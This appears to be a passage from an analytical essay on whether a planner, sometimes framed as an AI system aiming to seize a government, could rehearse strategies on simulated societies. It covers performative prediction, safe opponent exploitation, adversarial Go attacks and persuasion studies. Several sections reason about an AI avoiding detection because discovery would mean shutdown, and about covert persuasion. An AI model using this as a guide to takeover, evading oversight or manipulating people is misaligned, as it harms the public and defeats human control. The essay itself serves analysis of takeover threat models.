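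Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction. This is a good answer to the claim that public forecasts must defeat themselves, but it is less helpful to a forecaster who has to produce one. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the party's supporters gave its forecast half as much weight, so that the 0.5 became 0.25, the correct forecast would be 64%. If the party still announced 53.3%, turnout would be about 67%.

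### Finding the forecast by trial and error

A forecaster who doesn't know R can publish a forecast, use the outcome as the next forecast, and repeat. In the first example, the party first forecasts a turnout of 0.8, and the actual turnout is 0.4. It forecasts 0.4 at the next election and gets 0.6, then forecasts 0.6 and gets 0.5. The next two turnouts are 0.55 and 0.525. Each forecast is on the opposite side of the fixed point from the one before and half as far away, so the series converges to 0.533.

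Now suppose that supporters react more strongly:

R(ŷ) = 1.1 − 1.2ŷ, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

The fixed point is 50%, and a party that knew this could announce it and be right. If the party instead starts at 60% and uses each turnout as its next forecast, turnout is 38%, then 64.4%, 32.7%, 70.7% and 25.1%. Each correction leaves the forecast 1.2 times as far from the fixed point as before, until turnout reaches 0% in the ninth round. After that, turnout alternates between 100% and 0%.

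Small forecast errors can have lasting effects even in a market that would otherwise settle. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 model by Rothschild in which producers of an agricultural commodity respond to a public price forecast. If the forecast is perfect, the price swings less each season until it reaches equilibrium. If the forecast is imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether producers believe the forecast fully or partly.

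Palacio-Vera's own model suggests that whether a public forecast can be correct depends largely on whether people want to do the same as others or the opposite. He uses "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers" for people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. People in the model revise their expectations when they turn out to be wrong. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even where a private one could not be, because announcing it determines what everyone expects. A planner with that much credibility could therefore benefit from reflexivity. For example, if officials want to obey whichever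 authority their colleagues obey, a believed announcement that everyone has switched sides could make them switch.

### Performative prediction

Since 2020, machine learning researchers have extended this theory from a single public number to models that make separate predictions about many people. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative and describe their effect with a "distribution map", D(m), which gives the distribution of data that results when somebody uses model m to make decisions. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(m) is the same for every m.

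The performative risk of a model, PR(m), is its average error on D(m), the data it helps to produce. A model can be the best available in two ways. A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that results from its own use. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, with each model evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

The stable forecast and the forecast with the lowest error can differ even in a simple case. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, a video site estimates the probability f that a viewer will click on a video. It displays the video more prominently if f is high, so the true probability is 0.6 + 0.2f. The stable forecast is 75%, because viewers who get that forecast click 75% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.1875. If the site forecasts 83.3% instead, viewers click 76.7% of the time and the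 average squared error falls to 0.1833. This forecast is too high, but it makes clicking more common, and a more lopsided outcome is easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce a model's error: learning, which fits the model better to people as they are now, and steering, which changes the people or their circumstances so that the model does better. A planner who wants to influence a society mainly wants to steer, and usually cares more about the result than about the accuracy of the forecast.

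The more powerful a forecaster is, the more its forecasts can change what happens. A traffic service with millions of users can move a traffic jam from one road to another, while a small competitor can't. Morgenstern had already noticed that a monopoly forecast has a different effect from one of several competing forecasts. Likewise, a planner strong enough to overpower a society would change it the most, so data about present conditions would help that planner the least.

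### Why retraining needs more than one attempt

Organisations usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting the model again to the latest data and putting the new version to use. This is the same trial-and-error procedure that the party used. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the society's sensitivity, meaning how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β measures how much the slope of the error changes when the data change. (These letters are unrelated to those in Lucas's equations.) Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the turnout examples, which use squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. It is 0.5 in the first example and 1.2 in the second,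 so only the first converges. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining can go on forever without converging.

Convergence may not be desirable either. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. If ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to this model, and the data collected under it don't show that a better one exists.

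Retraining is realistic for a bank or a video site, which can adjust its model every month, but a planner who intends to seize control of a government gets one attempt. Even in the mild turnout example, the party needs five more elections after its first forecast to come within one percentage point of the fixed point. Collecting more data between attempts can reduce the number of attempts needed, but the response to a new model appears only after somebody has used it. The theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times, which is doubtful for an attack because a society that has already experienced one will probably respond differently to the next.

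The alternative is to model the response first and then choose a strategy using that model. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method of this kind, which is the closest method in this literature to rehearsal. The planner can run the party's trial and error on simulated elections instead of real ones. If the simulated population responds to forecasts as the real one does, the planner can find the fixed point before acting in public.

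Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the extra error from choosing a strategy with a model of how people respond into two parts. The first comes from limited data about those responses and shrinks as observations accumulate. The second comes from using the wrong kind of model, and no amount of data removes it. Running the simulation more times reduces neither part. Still, if the model is only slightly wrong and data are scarce, this approach can do better than one that assumes nothing about how people respond. Testing a strategy in simulation may therefore be the planner's best option even when the simulation is not very reliable.

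Data about past responses can also be uninformative. To separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the circumstances behind it, the planner needs cases where similar people in similar circumstances received different forecasts, which randomising some forecasts would provide. If every past forecast followed smoothly and predictably from the circumstances, the planner may not be able to tell from the records what the forecast itself did. A planner who has never acted on a forecast has no such records, and has to hope that the simulated agents react as real people would.

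### Accurate forecasts that are useless

In 1954, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that an accurate forecast exists if the response to it is continuous. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed how to find accurate forecasts efficiently even when the response jumps.

Accuracy here means that the forecaster is calibrated, so events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. This is different from calibrating a simulation. For n rounds, Perdomo's forecaster makes a prediction, observes what happens, and adjusts its prediction rule. For each later prediction, it applies one of those n rules, chosen at random. The random choice lets the method cope with jumps, and the remaining miscalibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The method requires outcomes to stay within a fixed range, and it allows forecasts to change what happens to people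 but not the characteristics the forecaster uses to describe them.

This does not help a planner who has only one attempt, because the n rounds take place on the real population. For the simplest kind of calibration, Perdomo's formula requires about 25,000 rounds to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that forecasts are on average within five percentage points of outcomes. Because this is a worst-case guarantee, far fewer rounds may be enough in practice, though probably more than one.

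Perdomo also showed that a calibrated forecaster can have the worst possible performative risk. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and just above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, because the errors cancel. But its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast could produce, because the event is then about as unpredictable as a coin toss. If the forecaster had always announced 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would have been 0.01. The calibrated forecaster can't learn this from its own record, which shows almost perfect calibration.

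### Predicting someone who wants to prove the forecast wrong

The people in these models respond to forecasts in fixed ways, and none of them is trying to prove the forecaster wrong. Philosophers have debated whether anyone could predict a person who was trying to do that. Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that nobody could, even if the laws of nature fully determine what people do and the forecaster keeps the forecast secret. He imagined a person whose overriding motive is to avoid being predictable. This person could obtain the same data and laws as the forecaster, repeat the calculation, and then do something other than the predicted action.

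David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument assumes, without saying so, that the forecaster and the avoider can both have enough time to finish their calculations. The forecaster has to work out everything the avoider will calculate in order to predict him, and the avoider has to repeat everything the forecaster calculates in order to escape. However long one of them has, the other could finish if given enough time, but it doesn't follow that both could finish in the same case. If the avoider has an hour, a forecaster with a day might succeed, but the avoider would then need more than an hour to repeat a day's work. Scriven had therefore not shown that the avoider is unpredictable in principle.

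The reply matters for rehearsal because it makes prediction depend partly on who has more resources. A planner with far more computing power than its opponents might work out what they will do before they can work out what it expects. (In Morgenstern's illustration, Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes, each man tries to anticipate the other.) But the reply doesn't help a forecaster whose forecast becomes known, because an avoider can then read the forecast instead of calculating it.

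Jenann Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) discusses counterpredictive devices, which are machines that act against any revealed prediction of their behaviour. For example, a lamp could have a sensor that turns the light on when the prediction is "off", and off when the prediction is "on". The lamp needs no free will or intelligence, and it obeys the laws of physics. A well-informed observer could easily predict what it does if they kept the prediction hidden from it, but not if they had to show it the prediction, because the prediction would then be one of the causes of what the lamp does. The lamp has no fixed point, for the same reason as the example in which the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at a forecast of one half.

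Reflexivity is therefore not limited to human minds. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who gave the example of an automatic fire-control system in which a computer predicts that a missile will miss its target and sends the missile a correction, so that it hits. Whether a prediction reaches people matters more to a planner than whether those people are free.

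### Acting on a rehearsal

A planner who keeps a rehearsal's forecasts secret but visibly acts on them, like the campaign that cancels its last rallies, has not kept them private in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. The equation y = R(ŷ) still holds because the forecast affects what the planner does, and other people react to that. If the rehearsal leaves out the planner's visible preparations, it predicts the outcome of a different plan from the one that will be carried out.

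Suppose a planner wants the officials of a country to obey a new authority and needs at least half of them. In the simulation, where nobody notices any preparations, 70% comply. The more compliance the planner expects, the more openly it prepares, and every ten points of expected compliance cost six points of actual compliance:

R(ŷ) = 0.7 − 0.6ŷ

A planner who prepares on the basis of the 70% figure gets 28%. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.7/1.6, or about 44%. The 1954 theorem guarantees that some forecast will come true, but here that forecast is below the half that the plan requires, so the plan fails.

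A planner who knew this could drop the plan or look for another with a better fixed point. For example, it might limit its preparations to what it would do if it expected 20% compliance, whatever the simulation predicts. Compliance would then be 58%, assuming the plan can work with so little preparation. But the planner has to know R to choose between these options, and R is hard to estimate without having tried something similar on real officials.

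If officials mainly copy one another, there may be several fixed points. Forecasts that 90% will obey and that 10% will obey could both be self-consistent, because each official would tend to do what they expect most others to do. Their initial expectations would determine which forecast comes true. A simulation could represent every official's motives correctly and still predict 90% when the real figure is 10%, because its agents started out slightly more confident that their colleagues would obey.

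## Opponents who adapt in order to win

The officials who decide whether to obey a new authority are thinking of their jobs and safety, and they care about the planner's success only as far as it affects these. The president the planner wants to replace keeps her office only if the plan fails.

Lucas's critique concerns people like the officials, who can help or hurt a planner when they re-optimise. Firms help, for example, when they respond strongly to a temporary tax credit. With an opponent like the president, the planner can expect any change of behaviour to hurt. In a zero-sum contest, any change that benefits the opponent harms the planner by the same amount. Few real conflicts are entirely zero-sum, since both sides usually want to avoid a ruined economy, but a struggle over who governs comes close.

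Choosing the strategy that did best across thousands of simulated campaigns adds to the danger, because that strategy probably owes part of its success to particular habits of the simulated opponents. A real opponent who recognises that the planner is relying on a habit can drop it.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern illustrated the problem in 1928 with a story by Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he hopes to catch a boat and escape Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him. Moriarty sees him leave and can follow in a faster train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury, but if Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on the train. Each man can always take the reasoning one step further.

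Even if Moriarty could simulate Holmes perfectly, any definite forecast he made would fail if Holmes could work out what it was. Holmes would do the opposite, as the lamp with the sensor does.

According to the economics blog Uneasy Money, Morgenstern reconsidered the problem after he began working with the mathematician John von Neumann. They found that the game has a solution if each man lets chance decide, using the right odds. In their 1944 book they gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes reaches Dover while Moriarty waits at Canterbury, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty rides past, because the chase then continues. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury with a probability of 60%, Moriarty averages 40 points at either station:

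- at Dover, 0.4 × 100 = 40
- at Canterbury, 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40

Likewise, if Moriarty goes to Dover with 60% probability, he averages 40 points whatever Holmes does. Neither can do better by changing his own odds, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call strategies that use chance mixed strategies.

Each man can now know the other's strategy exactly without wanting to change his own, so the forecast is stable, but it gives only odds. Moriarty knows everything about how Holmes will decide, and still catches him only 48% of the time. More rehearsal would not help him, or a planner whose opponent randomises well. But people are rarely good at randomising, and most governments don't try, so a planner may be tempted to bet on an opponent's habits.

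### The chance of being noticed

Rock-paper-scissors shows what a planner can gain or lose by betting that an opponent won't adapt. Suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time, which averages zero against any opponent. If an opponent has played 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, a planner who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, and so averages 0.25 a round as long as the opponent keeps playing that way. An opponent who notices will switch to scissors, and the planner will then lose 1 every round.

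If q is the chance that the opponent has noticed, the planner's average score is

0.25(1 − q) − q

which is zero when q is 20%. More generally, the break-even chance is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. A planner that would lose 99 times as much by being noticed as it stands to gain can accept only a 1% chance of it. An AI system that expects humans to shut it down if they discover its plan might be in roughly this position.

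If the planner keeps playing paper to the end of a 100-round match, it must go unnoticed for 80 rounds to break even. In a long match, a planner that sees the opponent switch can stop losing by returning to random play, but a planner halfway through a coup doesn't have that option.

Replacing a third of the planner's paper plays with rock is a better precaution than mixing in random play. Rock breaks even against the record and beats the scissors that a suspicious opponent would play. Playing randomly in half the rounds halves both the planner's gain against the record, to 0.125 a round, and its loss against an opponent who has noticed, to 0.5. The planner therefore still breaks even when the chance that the opponent has noticed is 20%.

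| Planner's strategy | Score against the record | Score against the best reply | Break-even chance of being noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 20% |
| Paper in half the rounds, random in the rest | +0.125 | −0.5 | 20% |
| Two-thirds paper, one-third rock | +0.167 | −0.333 | 33% |
| Random | 0 | 0 | Does not apply |

A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses against the best reply. In games where equilibrium play doesn't average zero, exploitability is how far the strategy's result against that reply falls short of what equilibrium play would guarantee. The planner can calculate exploitability without modeling how the opponent usually behaves, but must know every move the opponent could make.

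### Hedging against a wrong model

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) develops a general way to find hedges like the one with rock. It modifies the game so that the opponent has to follow the fitted model with probability p and can otherwise play however it likes. The planner's equilibrium strategy for this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. If p is 1, the planner plays the best response to the model, and if p is 0, it plays the ordinary equilibrium.

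For the rock-paper-scissors record above, the restricted Nash response is to always play paper if p is more than 8/9, and to play randomly if p is less than 2/3. Between those values, it plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. If there is a 20% chance that the opponent has noticed, this hedge earns about 0.07 a round, while always playing paper only breaks even. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy can earn more against the model without being more exploitable.

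They tested the method on two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a unit in which a player who always folds loses 750. For each of seven poker programs they built a model, typically from 5 million observed hands, and computed an approximate best response to it. They also computed a restricted Nash response, choosing p so that its exploitability would be about 100. Every strategy then played all seven programs and an eighth that played close to equilibrium. These are the results for four of the seven targets:

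| Target program | Best response: against target | Best response: average against all eight | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | +137 | −129 | +85 | +43 |
| A60 | +2,170 | −142 | +582 | +78 |
| A80 | +1,048 | −148 | +293 | +46 |
| S1399 | +118 | −11 | +112 | +58 |

The best responses did very well against the programs they were built to beat and mostly badly against the rest. A60 was a failed experiment that a well-prepared opponent could beat by more than 2,000, yet it beat all six best responses built for other programs. The near-equilibrium program beat A60 by only 93, but it did not lose to any of the others and averaged +56, about the same as the restricted responses.

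How much hedging reduced winnings depended on the target. Against S1399, a strong program, the restricted response kept 95% of the best response's winnings, but against the two weakest programs it lost almost three-quarters of them. Small changes in the opponent also affected the restricted response less. S1399 and S1239 came from the same method and differed only in how long their designers had run it. The best response to S1399 earned 75 against S1239, compared with 106 for the best response built for S1239 itself. The restricted response to S1399 earned 105 against S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response built for S1239.

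None of these poker programs was reacting to the strategy built to beat it. The best responses failed because they were played against a different opponent from the one in the model. A planner who optimises fully against a simulated society therefore takes a large risk even before anyone adapts. It is safer to target weaknesses that many opponents share. Johanson and colleagues also built an adaptive player that switched among four restricted responses, and it beat two unfamiliar competition programs by more than the near-equilibrium program did. A version that used best responses did poorly against them.

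The planner still has to choose p, which depends on how likely the real opponent is to behave like the simulated one. The planner can't get that probability from the simulation, because it is a judgement about how well the simulation matches the real opponent.

### Putting a limit on the loss

Another approach is to decide in advance how much to risk. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, gave the player an allowance, which caps the exploitability of whatever it plays next. In their experiments, the allowance starts large enough to permit any strategy, then shrinks when the player does worse than the equilibrium guarantee and grows when it does better. They added this rule to 24 opponent-predicting programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. Fifteen scored significantly better and none scored significantly worse, and the weaker programs improved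 most. A program that played at random, and so could not be exploited, came 20th of 25 in the original tournament because it could not take advantage of the many opponents with predictable habits.

Economists and computer scientists who study this problem call it safe opponent exploitation. Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm first conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking the payoff that equilibrium play guarantees, and later disproved their conjecture. Their method waits for "gifts", which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against equilibrium play, and then risks no more than those gifts were worth. Folding an unbeatable poker hand is a gift. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well against the equilibrium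 strategy of choosing at random, so a player who refuses to risk the guarantee can never exploit an opponent who plays rock too often.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly weaker standard. It shows that in rock-paper-scissors and similar games, a player can limit its expected loss to a fixed amount against any opponent, however long the match. The player can still win an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but this is guaranteed only against opponents who don't adapt to its moves. The method starts with almost entirely random play while a learning program runs alongside it, and doubles the weight on that program whenever the results suggest that random play is missing too many winnings.

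An opponent can also deliberately show a weakness and then punish any player who tries to exploit it. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) tested a player against this trick in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker. Their player looks for departures from equilibrium, computes a restricted response to them, and calculates how much that response could lose against a perfect reply. It rejects any strategy that could lose more than 0.15 chips a hand. Against the decoy, it lost 0.009 chips a hand, while the same player without the limit lost 1.25.

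The same experiments show that the kind of hedge matters, as it did in the example with rock. A player that used the same model of the opponent, but played the best response half the time and the equilibrium the other half, earned about as much, but its exploitability reached 2.04 chips a hand, almost 14 times the limit.

Safety made the player slow to act. Near the end of an 800-hand match, it earned an average of 0.21 chips a hand, while a player with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have earned 1.17. Small deviations took especially long to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about a thousand relevant observations to establish that an opponent makes some move 28% of the time instead of 10%. Of 12 opponents whose errors were spread thinly over many decisions, the player found enough evidence to act against one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000 hands.

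In principle, this limit on losses is what a planner worried about its simulation would want, because it holds even if the model of the opponent is completely wrong. But Li and Huang could calculate the worst case only because they had a complete list of the game's moves and their consequences. Nobody has such a list for a society. A government under attack can pass an emergency law, ask an old enemy for help or disconnect a network, and the simulation's designers may not have included the reply that defeats a plan. The methods also rely on playing the same game many times, so that small gains can make up for small risks.

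### How many steps ahead people think

A worst-case calculation assumes that the opponent finds the best reply, but most people stop reasoning before they reach it. If real opponents always found it, the planner could work out the best reply to each strategy and choose the strategy that does best against its reply, as the first mover in a leader-follower game (performative optimality has the same structure).

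Economists use a guessing game to measure how many steps of reasoning people take. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who expect the others to choose at random expect an average of 50 and guess 33, which counts as one step. Players who expect everyone else to guess 33 choose 22, which counts as two. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. The theory that classifies people by their number of steps, k, is called level-k reasoning.

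In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments, published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37, and many were close to 33 or 22. A player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to somebody who guessed 24. The best strategy is to think one step further than the other players, so it helps to know how far they go. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong later fitted a related theory to a range of other games and found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning described people's choices well.

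A planner who always plays paper is thinking one step ahead of an opponent whose past play favours rock. An opponent who works this out plays scissors. If the planner anticipates that and plays rock, it wins every round, but an opponent who has thought one step further plays paper and beats it. If the opponent has noticed nothing and still favours rock, the planner earns nothing by playing rock. The planner therefore has to predict both whether the opponent will notice and how many steps ahead it will then think.

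Laboratory results are only a rough guide to how deeply real opponents will reason. The players were mostly people with a few minutes to think and a small prize to win. A government that suspects an attack can have a team of analysts study the problem for a month, and some of them will probably ask what the attacker expects the government to do. Frightened leaders might instead seize on the first response that comes to mind. Experience also changes behaviour. In Nagel's experiments, guesses fell towards 0 as the same groups played again. Calibrating a simulated population on records from quiet times provides no data on how deeply people will think once alarmed, and agents built from language models may not reason to the same depth as people.

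### A superhuman player with a hidden weakness

Even extensive practice may not make these problems go away, because a player that beats every opponent it has met can still lose to a new one. The Go program KataGo learned largely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

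The attackers won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, although they were not good at Go themselves. In the best-known attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones, does not defend it in time as the attacker surrounds it, and loses the whole ring. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. Ordinary opponents had no reason to steer a game into such positions, so the problem did not show up in KataGo's record against them.

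KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a follow-up study, tested how well this worked. The researchers retrained an earlier attacker, which then won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developer added positions from that attack too, and the researchers retrained the earlier attacker again. This time it won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the December 2023 version examined 4,096 positions before each move.

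The defence helped, since neither of the new attackers came close to the original 97%, and each round forced the researchers to train another attacker. But it worked better against attacks KataGo had already faced than against new variations on the same idea. KataGo may have become harder to beat since May 2024.

The comparison is discouraging for a planner that has practised only on a simulated society. KataGo trained on exactly the right rules and still had a weakness that a determined opponent could find, while the planner's simulated society is at best an approximation of the real one. Real opponents could also do things no Go player can, such as change the rules.

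But the attackers' success also shows that rehearsal can work. They practised on a copy of their target, and what they learned carried over to the real one. It helped that they could play KataGo as often as they liked, and that it stayed the same from game to game until its developer retrained it, which took months. A society is harder to copy, and it changes without anyone retraining it. If the planner is an AI system, though, it is much easier to copy, and people with a copy could use the same method to look for its weaknesses before it acts.

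## How people and governments react once they notice

The objection to testing strategies on simulated societies assumes that people behave differently once they notice someone is trying to steer them. Psychologists have tested this on individuals since the early 1960s, mostly by warning some participants that a persuasive message was coming. Nobody can run such experiments on governments, so the evidence about organised groups comes from a few episodes in which one side changed its methods and the other had to respond.

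*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) examines persuasion knowledge, which is what a person believes about persuaders' goals and tactics and about how to cope with them. Most earlier theories of persuasion ignored this knowledge. A shopper who sees "only two left at this price" on a coat and recognises it as a sales tactic can give the claim less weight, and may think less of the shop. She may still buy the coat, because coping with a tactic doesn't always mean resisting it.

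The decision rules in Lucas's argument can change when people gain persuasion knowledge, meaning an understanding of how others try to influence them. For example, voters might stop trusting notes from neighbours once every household gets ten a week.

### What a warning does

*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of several decades of experiments on warnings. In a typical experiment, people heard or read an argument against something they believed, and some had learned a few minutes earlier that it was coming. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. A negative number means the warned group agreed less with the message than the comparison group did.

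| Warned people | Compared with | Experiments | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| After hearing the message | Unwarned people who heard it | 17 | −0.38 |
| The same, on a topic that affects them soon | The same | 6 | −0.92 |
| The same, on a topic that doesn't | The same | 6 | −0.01 |
| The same, after a distracting task | The same | 3 | +0.20 (could be chance) |
| After hearing the message | People who got neither warning nor message | 7 | +0.21 |
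| Before the message arrives | Unwarned people | 20 | +0.37 |

An effect of −0.38 means the average warned person ends up less convinced than about 65% of unwarned people. For topics that affect people soon, the figure is about 82%. In four of the six experiments behind that result, researchers told students about a new university policy, such as an extra set of final exams, and varied whether it would start soon or years later. The students who would have to sit the exams used the warning to prepare counterarguments, while the others hardly responded.

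People who were warned only that someone intended to persuade them resisted about as much as people who were told the topic and the speaker's position. A general suspicion that somebody is running a campaign may therefore harm a planner as much as a leak of the campaign's contents, if people care about the subject and have time to think. The resistance disappeared when the researchers gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the message.

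Warnings left part of the message's effect intact, since warned people still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message than people who had heard nothing. Together with the −0.38, this suggests that a warning removes about two-thirds of a message's effect. That estimate is rough because the two averages come from different sets of experiments and the 0.21 is imprecise.

The last row of the table shows the least expected result. People who knew a message was coming, but had not heard it yet, moved *towards* its position, mainly when they expected an expert to deliver it. The shift vanished if the researchers then cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting their self-respect, since someone who already half agrees won't feel gullible later. On topics that would affect them soon, people moved away from the message even before it arrived. So news of a coming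 campaign could briefly help or hurt the planner, depending on how much the audience has at stake.

### Knowing that a machine wrote it

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a message persuades less when readers are told that an AI wrote it, as the strong effect of warnings might suggest. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author.

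The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label. Yet the average change in support differed by only about a tenth of a point between that group and the unlabelled group. Given the margin of error, the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about two points, or a fifth. But older participants' support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

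These results fit fairly well with the experiments on warnings, despite the apparent contradiction. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and few participants can have had anything at stake. Warnings also made no difference on topics like these. The label revealed who had written the message without suggesting that the author had a hidden aim, which people would learn if somebody exposed a planner. All three groups could see equally well that the text was arguing for something.

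Other studies have found that labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive when a label credited them to AI rather than a human. It also describes one in which the penalty was minimal because the messages matched each reader's personality. But someone can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion, so ratings are weaker evidence than measured changes of opinion.

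Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They arranged almost 19,000 text conversations without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for success. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

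These results suggest that people find it hard to notice when a persuader makes false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A voter can know that somebody is trying to persuade her and still be unable to tell which claims to reject. Because nobody exposed the AI, the results don't show what exposure would do.

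The experiments also suggest that an AI would be less persuasive if it had to pass as human. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, participants found it more human, but its effect fell by 4.2 points and only matched that of the best human group. A system posing as a neighbour would have to write like one, and would lose most of its advantage over an expert in any one conversation. It could still hold far more conversations at once than an expert could.

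Debaters who had seen the AI's method did not catch up quickly. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI and read what it would have written in their place. Predictably, they then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation than before. It was harder to predict that their effect on opinion would rise by only one point, which could be chance.

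Most of the AI's persuasive effect faded without anyone resisting it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to indistinguishable from zero. A simulation that stops when the conversation ends would miss this loss. For a planner who needs people to vote a certain way the following year, it could matter more than any backlash.

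### A secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them, which broke the forum's rules. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed people's minds at three to six times the usual rate, judging by the marks that members award to successful arguments, and that no member voiced a suspicion that AI was involved. The draft never went through peer review, so the success rate is uncertain.

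The researchers ended the secrecy themselves by telling the forum's moderators. The moderators complained to the university and informed the members on 26 April 2025. Within days, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced that the company would make formal legal demands of the university and the research team. The university had at first given the lead researcher a warning and seen no reason to stop publication. After the outcry, it announced that the team would not publish the results and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly.

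All of these reactions were retaliation against the sender, not resistance to its messages. Resistance weakens a message's effect, while retaliation punishes the sender or takes away its means. A member who had changed his mind about a policy had no particular reason to change it back, and nobody has reported whether such members did. The experiments on warnings and labels measured only resistance, but a person can accept an argument and still want its author banned.

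Retaliation also requires far fewer people. A few moderators and lawyers were enough to end the Zurich project, although the forum had millions of members. Suppose a planner simulates a hundred thousand voters and finds that exposure would reduce support by two points. That forecast could be right and the plan could still fail, because the simulation's designer didn't think to include the moderators, prosecutors or bank officials who could close the planner's accounts.

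### Terrorists who switched methods

Organised opponents can change their whole plan instead of just resisting. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied how international terrorists responded to new defences. Here governments are the planners, who chose a policy based on past attacks, and the terrorists are the people who notice it and adapt.

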